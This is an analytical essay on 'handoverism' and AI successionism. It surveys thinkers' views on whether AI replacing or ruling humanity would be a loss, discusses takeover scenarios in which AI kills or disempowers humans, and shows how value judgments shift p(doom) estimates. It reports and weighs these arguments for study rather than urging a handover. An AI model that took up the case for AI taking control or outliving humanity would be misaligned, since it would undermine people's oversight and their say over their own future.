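In late 2026 a public argument began over "handoverism", the idea that humanity will or should give AI control over its future. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, describes a gentle, voluntary transfer, in contrast to a takeover. Future D begins with such a transfer. The term "handoverism" covers both a forecast ("will") and a recommendation ("should"), which has made the argument worse.

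In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expects superintelligence to rule over humans permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome" but could see no other, and he thought it much better than what he feared most, which was that everyone might die. He finds replacement, in the sense of humans losing control, acceptable only compared with death, and he doesn't call it good. Teslo says many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community support a handover. Teslo had lived in the city for three weeks when she wrote her essay, and it is unclear whether someone as resigned as the lab employee would count as a supporter.

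Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has rejected the idea of a handover to AI, and so has the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Williams doubts Amodei's denial, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have made more explicit statements in favour. Mowshowitz accepts that the denial matches Amodei's public record but thinks it settles little. He thinks every alternative to a handover proposed so far, other than not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, a company could sincerely oppose a handover and still bring one about.

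In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit gives a less flattering explanation for the warmer attitudes. He argues that people who build AI while fearing its effects are under pressure to find a story in which they are heroes and the future is good, and that successionism is one such story. This may explain why the view spreads near AI labs, but it does not show whether the view is right. The people Kulveit has in mind could reply that fear of replacement has psychological causes too.

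Several of these people have similar expectations about who will be in charge. Moravec says the future belongs to intelligences beyond human constraints. Musk expects humans to live like pets, and Teslo's lab employee expects an AI to rule humans. Paul Christiano expects humans to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence without better alignment. He counts AI takeover among the ways humanity could ruin its future, while Moravec calls the same loss of control passing the torch.

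Unlike Moravec's forecast, Christiano's depends on alignment failing and includes numerical probabilities. Moravec, Page, Sutton, Hanson, Verdon and Faggella give no probability of replacement in the statements described here. Sutton and Moravec call the arrival of advanced AI "inevitable", but that is a weaker claim than that AI will kill or outlast everyone, so it doesn't show how likely they think replacement is.

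### How they would judge futures A to D

None of the six has judged the test futures, so the entries below are inferences from their statements. "Good" and "acceptable" are defined at the start of this section.

| Person | What he looks for in a successor | A: all humans die, and unfeeling AI remains | B: AI kills all humans, and conscious AI flourishes | C: AI controls nearly everything, and humans live well | D: humans freely hand over the world and dwindle |
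|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Descent from humanity; he expects consciousness | Unclear | Perhaps acceptable | Acceptable, at least for a time | Good |
| Page | Not reported | Unclear | Unclear | Probably acceptable | Probably acceptable |
| Sutton | Greater intelligence | Unclear | Perhaps acceptable | Probably acceptable | Good |
| Hanson | Inherited human culture, and freedom to change | Unclear | Unclear; he thinks it unlikely soon | Probably acceptable | Probably good |
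| Verdon | Growing intelligence; he expects consciousness | Unclear | Perhaps acceptable | Probably good | Good |
| Faggella | Consciousness, wisdom and power | Bad | Depends on whether the AIs are worthy | Depends on whether the AIs are worthy | Good if the AIs are worthy |

These writers come closest to agreement on D, where nobody kills anyone and the successors flourish. Their view of B is much harder to infer, because they compare replacement to having children, passing a torch or retiring, none of which involves killing. Faggella could argue that an AI that murdered eight billion people had shown it lacked wisdom, or that what it does over the next billion years matters far more than the murders.

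C doesn't specify whether the AI systems feel anything. Faggella would need to know this to judge C, because if they feel nothing, a galaxy of machines with a few contented humans would spread his "flame" no further than Earth does now.

Faggella is the only one whose stated values clearly make A a disaster. Moravec and Verdon expect advanced machines to be conscious, so they don't plan for A. None of them makes creativity much of a condition for accepting replacement, though Sutton admires it in AI systems and cites a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo. Someone who shared Verdon's hope of spreading consciousness to the stars but doubted that machines will ever feel anything could be as frightened of AI as Yudkowsky is.

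## Whether replacement by AI would be a loss

The case for accepting replacement by AI rests on four premises:

1. What matters about a being is what its mind is like. Its species and the material it consists of don't matter in themselves.
2. AI systems could have everything that matters as fully as humans do.
3. The AI systems that actually replace humans probably would have it.
4. The replacement need not harm the people alive at the time, or else what it brings about outweighs the harm.

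If all four are true, a future in which AI replaces humans need not be worse than one in which humans carry on. The first two establish only that some imaginable replacement would be acceptable, not that the likely one would be. Jan Kulveit says in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treat it as support for the much bolder claim that whatever succession happens by default will be good.

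### Preferring one's own kind

Suppose a woman discovers that her oldest friend has a computer in his skull instead of a brain, but that he thinks and feels exactly as she had always believed. She probably wouldn't decide that his pain had never mattered. Larry Page's charge of speciesism relies on this kind of intuition. To someone who shares it, caring about what a mind is made of seems as arbitrary as caring about skin colour.

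Nina Panickssery accepts much of this in her essay *Why I am not a successionist*. She agrees that a definition of moral value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify, but denies that this settles what people should choose. She prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and objects that successionists ask her to do the equivalent for the whole species and be glad about it.

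Panickssery would accept descendants as different from her as humans are from chimps, provided that each generation came from the last and had its approval. She contrasts this with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She might even accept a computer simulation in which her family lived and evolved at enormous speed, if every generation in it had a real life. So descent matters more to her than being biological. Robin Hanson's claim that AIs are literally our descendants therefore addresses what she cares about, but she would probably class the AI systems that companies are building with the llamas.

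A commenter replied that people also have a hardwired urge to hurt those who oppose them, and that being hardwired is no reason to endorse it. Someone else found the comparison unfair because that urge sabotages people's other aims, whereas they can keep their love of their own kind without giving up anything else. The first commenter answered that keeping this love does mean giving something up, since a world reserved for humans might contain less happiness and less variety of thought than one that also had room for sentient AIs.

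The comparison with family supports Panickssery on some questions more than on others. Parents may feed their own child first, but they may not kill a neighbour's child to benefit their own family. Similarly, partiality would not excuse mistreating conscious AIs that already exist. It gives people a much better reason not to create their own replacements, because a being that is never built cannot be wronged. The analogy with racism is also weakest here, since racists harm people who exist.

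A preference gives no reason to people who don't share it, though. Panickssery acknowledges that it would be odd to expect strangers to prefer her family to theirs. She relies on most people wanting their descendants to exist, which gives them a common cause. Someone who would rather see AIs flourish can appeal to a preference too. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* compares the choice to replacing forests, and would happily replace many poorer forests with a magnificent one, but not every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too.

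The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a different reason to mind humanity's disappearance, one that doesn't depend on biology. He argues that part of valuing something is wanting it to last. Humanity's disappearance would end beautiful singing, close friendships, family celebrations and jokes, and a person who loves these things won't feel that other good things make up for losing them. How much would be lost depends on what the AIs that replace humans are like. If they inherit laughter and love from human culture, as Hanson expects, much of what Scheffler wants to keep would survive.

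### Doubt about machine consciousness

A machine might do everything a person does but feel nothing. Some philosophers think consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, in which case a suitable computer could have it. Others think it requires some feature of living bodies that no program can reproduce. If the second group is right, and if only beings that can feel have lives that matter, then futures B and D are impossible and any attempt to bring them about would end in something like A.

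Asking AI systems whether they are conscious won't resolve the doubt, because they might claim or deny it for unrelated reasons. Kulveit points out that an AI persona can gain attention and resources by claiming to be conscious and arousing people's protective instincts, so such personas tend to spread in unmoderated settings. Companies have the opposite incentive and often instruct their AI systems to deny being conscious.

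Paul Christiano worries about a future in which developers can optimise AI systems to seem sympathetic. If people sympathise with every system that seems to deserve it, they lose the ability to steer towards the ones that actually do. Anyone who pointed this out might look like a moral monster. He also recognises the opposite danger, since humans have often been terrible to creatures that deserved better.

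One response is to discount the value of an AI future by the chance that the AIs aren't conscious. Suppose a human future is worth 100, and an AI future is worth 100 if the AIs are conscious and 0 if they aren't. If there is a 70% chance that they are, the AI future has an expected value of 70. A utilitarian who favours AI can reply that conscious AIs might have richer experiences than humans, perhaps because their designers made them more efficient in ways that matter morally. To match the human future, an AI future would have to be worth about 143 if the AIs are conscious, since 0.7 × 143 is about 100.

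But this calculation doesn't account for how the risk is distributed. If all the AIs have similar designs, they are probably either all conscious or all unconscious, so the 30% is a chance that nobody ever feels anything again. People who care only about expected value can accept that gamble if the potential gain is big enough. Those who want to be confident that something worthwhile will survive should reject it, or at least postpone the decision until they understand consciousness better. Kulveit argues for caution more broadly, on the grounds that humans don't yet understand consciousness, meaning or value well enough to know what they would be destroying.

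None of this shows that machines can't be conscious. It mainly counts against confidence that the particular AIs that replace us will be.

### What the actual successors might be like

Christiano's best guess was once that the most important question in moral philosophy is which unaligned AIs would be good successors. An aligned AI could spread through the universe and do what humans want, but an unaligned one might also make the universe better by flourishing on its own terms.

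He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. The definition deliberately sets aside what happens to people on Earth and considers only how the AI would use the rest of the universe.

When pressed, Christiano guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AI would recover 25% of the expected value lost by failing to align it. He was very uncertain, and thought that further reflection could lower the figure to 0% or raise it above 90%. An average of 25% is well below his standard for a good successor, but some unaligned AIs could be much better than others. If some were as good as aligned AIs and the rest were worthless, an average of 25% would mean that one in four met his standard.

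Many people are more hopeful about replacement by AI because they think of AIs as children. Christiano argues that it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations, so people who imagine AI children spreading through the galaxies and making strange art should also imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies and maximising something like profit. He thinks neither comparison is remotely accurate, so we can't use either to decide whether to welcome what AI systems would do.

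He also separates whether an AI's welfare matters from whether its choices would make the universe better, two questions that people who sympathize with AI tend to merge. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment but still be a terrible choice to run the galaxy, just as a person's right not to suffer doesn't entitle them to rule.

Nate Soares often hears the objection that people who want to align AI are biased towards human values. He replies in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (Soares, 2023) that he would count a future full of strange artificial minds having their own kind of fun as a win, even if he could barely understand it. He fears that AI will instead make the future bleak, with no fun or wonder of any sort. Humans have selfish desires, such as a taste for vanilla ice cream, and broader ones, such as the wish that alien minds should get whatever satisfies them. He thinks the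 broader desires are still human ones. Being fond of an ant queen doesn't make her fond of us, and an AI won't care about other minds unless someone finds out how to make it care.

Soares says he is stating this position more than arguing for it. He gives a fuller comparison in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*. He expects humanity's current approach to AI to produce much worse outcomes than a random alien species would. He finds it plausible, though much harder to predict, that the aliens would do much worse than humans. He also thinks unassisted humans would do much worse than a friendly superintelligence, so he doesn't want a future without AI.

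Much of the disagreement is about how closely an AI's values have to resemble ours before we would be glad to see them fulfilled. Soares's opponents often accuse him of relying on the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that this stereotype is a large part of why many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good, expect unaligned AI to create almost nothing of value. The evidence for this is a Twitter poll, so it is weak.

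In the comments under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano summarizes the view he attributes to people like Hanson and Richard Sutton. On this view, humans would prefer a universe shaped by human wishes, but they shouldn't make enormous sacrifices for it or keep AI systems as slaves forever. They wouldn't want AIs to do that to them if the positions were reversed, and they have benefited from earlier changes in values that their ancestors might have preferred to prevent. Sterile outcomes like a universe of paperclips would undermine this case, but Hanson and Sutton think such outcomes are wildly unrealistic. Christiano thinks Soares had not engaged with the important parts of this view, and that Hanson hardly understands Soares's view.

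Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* is about how agents with different values should treat one another. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as humans across the board.) Carlsmith likes a very short argument for fearing AI: it would be a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He says this argument is far from airtight. It gives a reason for fear without showing whether the new species would do anything worthwhile.

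Carlsmith's later essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* discusses an attitude he calls deep atheism, a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. Someone with this attitude expects nothing good to happen unless somebody with good values makes it happen, and so may want extreme control over the universe. Carlsmith observes that humans and AIs both have this ambition in Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of AI risk, which makes the conflict look more like a struggle between two parties that distrust each other than like good against evil. This doesn't show that the mistrust is mistaken, and the ant queen still doesn't care about us. But anyone who distrusts AIs merely because their values differ has some reason to distrust other humans too.

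### Better or worse than an empty universe

If an asteroid killed everyone and no intelligent life ever returned, all the value of the future would be lost. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that people wrongly apply this reasoning to AI takeover. After a takeover, AIs could build an advanced civilisation and fill the universe with intelligent beings. The essay therefore concludes that a utilitarian who cares about the long run shouldn't treat the two catastrophes alike.

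This is a good reason not to assume that takeover destroys everything. But an AI civilisation could be worse than the asteroid. An expanding AI that feels nothing and creates nothing of value could take galaxies that valuable alien life would otherwise have spread into, while an asteroid would leave those galaxies untouched.

An AI civilisation could also be full of suffering. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour efficiently, so a superintelligence might give its robot workers something like pain. Humans feel empathy partly because their ancestors needed one another, so a single ruling superintelligence that needed nobody might have no empathy to restrain it. How likely this is depends on how simple a system can be and still suffer, which nobody knows.

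For people with suffering-focused views, who give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, the main question about a successor is whether it creates misery. They may care little that an unaligned AI creates no art or joy. On this view, future A has an advantage once the killing is over, because nothing there can ever suffer again. Future B is slightly worse if even flourishing AIs sometimes suffer. Almost everyone else who thinks the successors' experience matters would rank B above A.

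### An unaligned AI that might be worth trusting

Many people who work on alignment think no unaligned AI could be a good successor. Christiano tries to show that at least some could, with a plan he admits is implausible. In this plan, humans simulate a planet, wait until evolution produces an intelligent civilisation there, and hand over the real world when that civilisation is slightly less mature than human civilisation. The simulated beings would think much faster than humans, and because they already live in computers, they would face less danger from ecological collapse and from their own AI.

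If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its home and receive another from somebody else. Christiano thinks this exchange would be much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction. But selfish civilisations would keep their homes and accept new ones as well. So before handing over control, the simulators would test whether the simulated beings would do the same for others, and let only the generous ones out. The simulators would also have a selfish reason to be generous, because they might be in somebody else's simulation, undergoing the same test.

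He himself calls this argument insane, and it gives no practical method for building AI. It also depends on predicting how aliens would behave, which may be as hard as aligning an AI. But it suggests that an AI's values can be good without being copied from ours. In the simulation, the good values would come from a history like ours, which the AI systems companies train do not have.

Even so, Christiano would much rather build an aligned AI than an unaligned one that is probably good, because an aligned AI leaves people time to think before they make an irreversible decision. If they conclude that other minds should fill the universe, they can still create them. A recent piece in Forethought's newsletter challenges part of this reasoning, arguing that AIs will make much better decisions than humans on many important subjects. It argues that people should hand over to AIs that revise their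 values through careful philosophical reflection, because an AI that locked in roughly the values people have now would probably miss almost all possible value.

Kulveit would let people do more of this reflection first. He thinks individuals could become far wiser, and humanity as a whole even more so. If that wiser humanity chose to hand over control, the decision would be very different from letting competition force a handover today. A commenter objected that AI is improving much faster than human biology or institutions, citing how much conflict remains eight decades after the United Nations was founded. This is a reason to doubt that waiting is feasible, but if waiting is impossible, people have less reason to expect the handover to go well.

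### Whether the people alive now would survive

Even if AI successors would be wonderful, they might kill everyone to take over. Christiano gives about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, and he disagrees with Soares and Yudkowsky about how certain those deaths are. He thinks a takeover would probably be a mistake even without the deaths.

Christiano starts from the observation that humans care a little about the wishes of creatures too weak to resist them. Humans kill cows for meat, but not for trivial gains. If AI systems had even a trace of this attitude, they might leave humans alone, because doing so would take so few of their resources. Christiano considers an AI that devotes a trillionth of its resources to respecting weaker beings. If it controlled 4 × 10²⁰ stars, the lower estimate of the cosmic endowment, that share would be 400 million stars.

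In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky replies that human kindness arose from a long list of accidents that machine learning is very unlikely to repeat in full. Humans needed to trade favours, used empathy to understand each other, and weren't clever enough to keep exact track of who owed what. Christiano doesn't think this list justifies near certainty that AI won't be kind at all.

Soares objects that even a kind AI might do something terrible. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but he would rather use the money to help them become wiser and learn the meaning of friendship, if it could. Powerful beings who help weaker ones this way could ruin them by the weaker ones' own standards. Christiano answers that most people would notice that the fish objected and try something else, and that someone worried about doing damage can always leave the fish alone.

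Others were less optimistic about human kindness. One commenter loathes factory farming and would spend much of their own money to end it, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. Another asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth of cruelty, such as a wish to watch its enemies suffer. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* later reopened the dispute because its author felt it had never been resolved.

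### Killing and consent

Suppose AIs killed everyone but then created a future as good as any humans could have had. The philosopher Peter Singer and two co-authors wrote that the worst thing about human extinction would be the absence of future generations, which would be far worse than billions of painful deaths. Many people use this reasoning to argue that almost any sacrifice is justified to prevent extinction. But if AI successors could supply the future generations, the same reasoning implies that the loss would be far smaller and would consist of the killing.

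Carlsmith thinks an ethics that cares only about arranging the universe in the best possible pattern is dangerous. The creatures that already exist are unlikely to fit the pattern, so a strict utilitarian with enough power would have the same reason to kill them as a paperclip maximiser would. Most people also value what he calls niceness. They wouldn't kill everyone in an alien civilisation with different values, even if they woke up there with the power to do it. If it would be wrong for humans to kill the aliens, it is also wrong for AIs to kill humans, as they do in B.

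Accepting D but rejecting B therefore depends on a view about the morally acceptable ways for a future to come about, which no forecast can establish.

Whether D would be free of harm depends on what "freely" means. Billions of people would have to agree, and Panickssery thinks most of them don't want AI to replace humanity in the foreseeable future. If a majority handed over the world, the minority would lose it too. Kulveit argues that since most people want their children to inherit the future, the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. He adds that people living now have no right to decide this for all the humans who might otherwise exist. But if people who might exist have a claim, it isn't clear why AIs that might exist wouldn't have one too.

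Consent is also hard to recognise when one side is much better at persuasion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander tells an optimistic story in which AIs resemble humans but are smarter, and some humans merge with them. The AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember their human ancestors fondly. The remaining humans stay on Earth or die out, maybe because they enjoy sexbots more than real relationships. As with Moravec's robot buyers, nobody forces them, but they don't seem to have been asked whether they want the species to end.

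### Three views of what is bad about extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as people distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or cuts lives short. Torres sorts views on extinction by what they claim beyond this.

On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the harm done while it happens. Torres broadly holds this view, and imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone that having children is wrong. If its arguments were good and it coerced nobody, the species could disappear over 120 years without anything bad happening. But a violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible. People who knew that their whole species was dying would also lose the comfort of thinking that life would go on elsewhere.

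Further-loss views hold that humanity's absence is bad in itself or because of what disappears with it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only the death of everyone ends the human future. On this view, even painless, voluntary extinction can be terrible. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in the nineteenth century that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

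Pro-extinctionists believe that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Some think life contains too much suffering, and others point to the damage humans do to the rest of nature. Almost all oppose killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only through people choosing not to have children. If something killed everyone, pro-extinctionists would regard the deaths as dreadful but the resulting absence of humans as an improvement.

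Torres applies these views mainly to an AI with no moral value of its own, as in A. Extending them to B and D shows that whether replacement would be a loss depends heavily on what the successors are like.

| View | A: all humans die, and unfeeling AI remains | B: AI kills all humans, and conscious AI flourishes | D: humans freely hand over the world and dwindle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the process can be bad | Terrible if the deaths are violent or premature | Terrible because of the killing | Not bad if nobody suffers or dies early |
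| The lost future is a further loss | Terrible, mostly because of what never happens | Killing, plus whatever the AIs fail to carry on | Bad only if the AIs fail to carry on enough |
| Being extinct is better | Bad deaths, but a better state afterwards | Bad deaths; the state afterwards depends on whether AIs suffer or do damage | Good if the AIs neither suffer nor do damage |

The first row is the simplest argument for accepting D, because it doesn't require the AIs to be conscious or to do anything worthwhile. It doesn't support B, however wonderful the AIs' civilisation may be. On a further-loss view, the quality of the successors matters in both cases, and could matter far more than the killing. Benatar's reasons for objecting to new human lives might also apply to new AI lives, so a pro-extinctionist who shares them may not welcome flourishing AIs.

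### Why successionist ideas spread

Kulveit traces successionism partly to AI builders' wish to be heroes despite the dangers of their work. He lists other sources of discomfort, including sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of a catastrophe, a wish to be on the winning side, and the conflict between fear of AI and the belief that technological progress is good. Whether or not an ideology is true, it can spread by relieving this discomfort.

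He thinks the ideology draws on ideas that are already popular. Some make humanity seem less worth saving, for instance by highlighting its cruelty and treatment of animals. Others present AIs as children or as an oppressed group that deserves inclusion, or replacement as the direction of history.

Kulveit says that he isn't examining whether these claims are true, though he believes that successionism is both false and dangerous. His explanation of why people believe it can't show that it is false. Discovering that every successionist wanted to feel like a hero would make none of the four premises more or less plausible, and judging them would still require examining the premises themselves.

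If Kulveit is right that successionism is popular near AI labs because it is comforting, its popularity there is little reason to believe it. Suppose that 30% of the staff at AI companies would accept successionism whether it were true or false, because it would comfort them equally either way. Then learning that 30% accept it is no evidence either way. Kulveit does not measure whether comfort explains the view's popularity.

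One of the first commenters objected to explaining opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments, and pointed out that someone could write much the same essay about the AI safety movement. A very high p(doom) can also be comforting, because further bad news changes little and people who expect to lose anyway feel less responsible for the result. That comfort doesn't refute a high p(doom) either.

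### Which premises are matters of fact

Of the four premises, only the claim that species and material don't matter is purely moral. The other three each depend both on facts about the world and on what is good or permissible.

| Premise | Factual question | Moral question |
|---|---|---|
| Species and material don't matter in themselves | None | May people prefer their own kind? |
| AIs could have everything that matters | Can machines feel, love and make moral choices? | Which of these abilities matter? |
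| The actual successors probably would have it | What will AI systems be like, and what will they do? | How valuable would their activities be? |
| The harm is avoidable or outweighed | Would AIs kill people, and would people agree to a handover? | Can a good future justify killing, and whose consent is necessary? |

Soares and Hanson disagree largely about facts. Both would be glad to see strange minds flourish, but Soares doubts that the AIs humans are on course to build will flourish. Evidence that AI systems were turning out conscious and kind, and would spare the people alive now, could therefore bring the two much closer. The same evidence wouldn't address Panickssery's objection, because she could believe all of it and still not want AIs to replace her descendants.

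## How one forecast yields several values of p(doom)

Someone who decides that flourishing AIs would be worthy heirs to humanity may lower their p(doom) without learning anything new about what AI will do. They no longer count some futures as doom, so they leave the probabilities of those futures out of the total. A short formula lets us calculate how much a change in values alone can change p(doom).

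### The threshold formula

For an evaluative definition,

p(doom) = the sum of P(i) over every future i for which V(i) < t

Here i stands for one possible future. The futures must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. P(i) is the probability a person gives to future i, V(i) is the value they place on it, and t is their value threshold. Their p(doom) is the total probability of the futures they value below t.

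P represents what a person expects to happen, while V and t represent what they care about. A descriptive definition replaces the test "V(i) < t" with one such as "no humans are alive in i", so it doesn't depend on V or t.

The formula uses V only to check whether a future falls below the threshold, and if it does, adds that future's whole probability to p(doom). A small change in the value assigned to a likely future can therefore change p(doom) a lot if it crosses the threshold, while even a large change has no effect if it doesn't.

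### One forecast and five definitions

Suppose a forecaster gives the seven test futures these probabilities: A 8%, B 7%, C 20%, D 10%, E 5%, F 25% and G 25%. The figures are invented. Suppose also that AI kills the humans in A, that the humans in D eventually die out, and that the AIs in C are conscious, free and flourishing.

| What counts as doom | Futures that count | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| No humans are left | A, B, D | 25% |
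| AIs are in control | A, B, C, D | 45% |
| No flourishing, free minds hold the future | A, E | 13% |
| AIs or rulers kill or oppress people | A, B, E | 20% |
| The future realises less than most of the value attainable under human control | A, B, C, D, E, F | 75% |

The last row gives p(doom) on the view that AI successors add too little value to make up for the loss of human control. The highest figure is nearly six times the lowest, even though every figure comes from the same forecast.

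Similar figures can also cover different futures. The 25% for "no humans are left" and the 20% for killing or oppression share only A and B, which total 15 percentage points. The rest of the 25% is a peaceful handover, and the rest of the 20% is a human dictatorship.

The figure in the third row depends on the assumption about C. If the AIs in C feel nothing, flourishing minds don't hold most of that future, and the figure rises from 13% to 33%. Even the forecast involves value judgments, since two people who agree on how humans will live may still divide the 50% between F and G differently.

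*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Even a standard method for estimating the probabilities would not remove any of the five rows.

Ruth and Ivan, two imaginary people who accept the invented forecast, illustrate how V and t work separately. Ruth adds up wellbeing over the whole future and counts the lives of conscious AIs as much as human lives. Ivan counts only human lives. Both set an empty universe at 0 and future G at 1, and think life under the dictatorship in E would be worth nothing on balance.

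| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | p(doom) if t = 0.001 | p(doom) if t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's values | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 1 | 13% | 38% |
| Ivan's values | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | 1 | 20% | 75% |

With the low threshold, a future has to be almost worthless to count as doom, and Ruth's and Ivan's values of p(doom) differ by only 7 points. The high threshold makes F count as doom for both of them. It also makes C and D count as doom for Ivan, who sees nothing of value in them except a few contented humans.

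### Doubt about values

Many people are unsure whether Ruth or Ivan is right. They can add a second set of weights to the formula:

p(doom) = the sum of P(i) × q(i) over every future i

where q(i) is their confidence that future i falls below the threshold. Take someone who is 60% confident in Ruth's values and 40% confident in Ivan's, with t at 0.5. A, E and F are below the threshold on both views, so they contribute their full 38%. B, C and D are below it only on Ivan's view, so they contribute 40% of their combined 37%, or 14.8%. The total is about 53%.

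The same person could instead average the values first and then compare the average with the threshold. B is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is above 0.5, and C and D are worth almost the same. None of the three counts as doom, so p(doom) is 38%. If the person's confidence in Ruth's values falls to 40%, B is worth 0.4, so all three count and p(doom) rises to 75%. With the weighted formula, it would rise only from about 53% to about 60%.

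Both calculations are legitimate, but they measure different things. The weighted formula gives the probability that the future falls below the threshold on the correct moral view. The other method gives the probability of a future that the person would rate below the threshold given their current doubts. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell which method the person used.

Doubt about whether machines can feel belongs in P instead, because it concerns whether the world will turn out like A or B. Someone counts this doubt twice if they lower both the probability and the value of B because machines may not be conscious.

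### Different forecasts behind one figure

Different forecasts can also yield the same p(doom). Suppose a second forecaster gives 25% to A, 75% to G and nothing to the other five. If doom means that no humans are left, both forecasters report 25%, although the first gives only 8% to A and 25% to G. The second forecaster would report 25% under all five definitions, because A meets every one of them and G meets none.

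The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, work through a similar case with a chain of events. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. It arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the main decisions with probability p₂, which for them includes cases where people hand those decisions over willingly. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI is unable to correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. Doom can come about in either of the last two ways, so

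p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first term is 12.5% and the second is 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner chose this and other sets of numbers to illustrate how people might arrive at the figures they have published. The table shows the probabilities that three of these sets imply for the other possible outcomes.

| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | p(doom) | No transformative AI | Transformative AI without takeover | Takeover by AI that stays good for humans | Takeover of any kind |
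|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 19% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 20% | 0% | 70% | 11% | 30% |
| 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 15% | 0% | 20% | 65% | 80% |

The first two rows have almost the same p(doom), but transformative AI has an even chance of never arriving in the first and is certain to arrive in the second. Growiec and Prettner conclude that such scenarios are not equivalent, because they lead to different economic growth and human welfare.

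Growiec and Prettner's definition of doom also contains a value judgment. They describe doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and they expect any AI takeover to be irreversible and to end people's ability to interfere. Under a purely descriptive definition of disempowerment, every takeover would therefore count as doom, and the third row's figure would be 80% instead of 15%. The 65-point difference comes from futures in which AI rules permanently but serves human interests, which they call "cornucopia".

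Forecasts with the same p(doom) can also differ in timing. If humanity faces the same risk of extinction every year forever, p(doom) without a deadline is 100%, however small the risk. As Growiec and Prettner note, humanity's expected remaining lifespan is 1 divided by the annual risk. A risk of 1% a year gives about 100 years, and a risk of 0.01% gives about 10,000.

### Why decision theory keeps probability and value apart

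Someone going for a walk has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory distinguishes states of the world, which the walker has beliefs about but cannot control, from outcomes, which the walker likes or dislikes. Rain is a state, and a miserable wet walk is an outcome. In the theory, the walker chooses the option with the highest expected value.

For this to work, the probability of rain must not depend on how much anyone minds getting wet. One of Savage's axioms requires this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that a person who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails should still prefer heads when the prize is different, because the prize doesn't change how the coin will land.

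An evaluative p(doom) is like the probability of a miserable walk. Two walkers may agree on a 30% chance of rain. If one hates getting wet and the other enjoys it, the probability of a miserable walk is 30% for the first and zero for the second. Both figures are valid, but neither should be used as a weather forecast.

An evaluative p(doom) causes trouble when someone multiplies it by a fixed number for how bad doom is. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 10% to A, 20% to C and 70% to G. She values A at 0 and G at 1, and her threshold for doom is 0.5. At first she values C at 0.6, but after thinking more about human freedom she lowers this to 0.4.

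| | C is worth 0.6 | C is worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from A | 10% × 1 = 10% | 10% × 1 = 10% |
| Expected loss from C | 20% × 0.4 = 8% | 20% × 0.6 = 12% |
| Total expected loss | 18% | 22% |
| p(doom) | 10% | 30% |
| p(doom) × a fixed badness of 1 | 10% | 30% |

Her expected loss has risen by less than a quarter, but her p(doom) has tripled. Multiplying p(doom) by a fixed badness of 1 treats C as no loss until it is below the threshold, and as bad as A after that.

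An adviser might make this worse by raising the badness of doom from 1 to 1.5, reasoning that she now cares more about human freedom, so doom must be worse for her than before. The product is then 45%. The adviser has counted her one change of mind about C twice, once in the probability and once in the badness.

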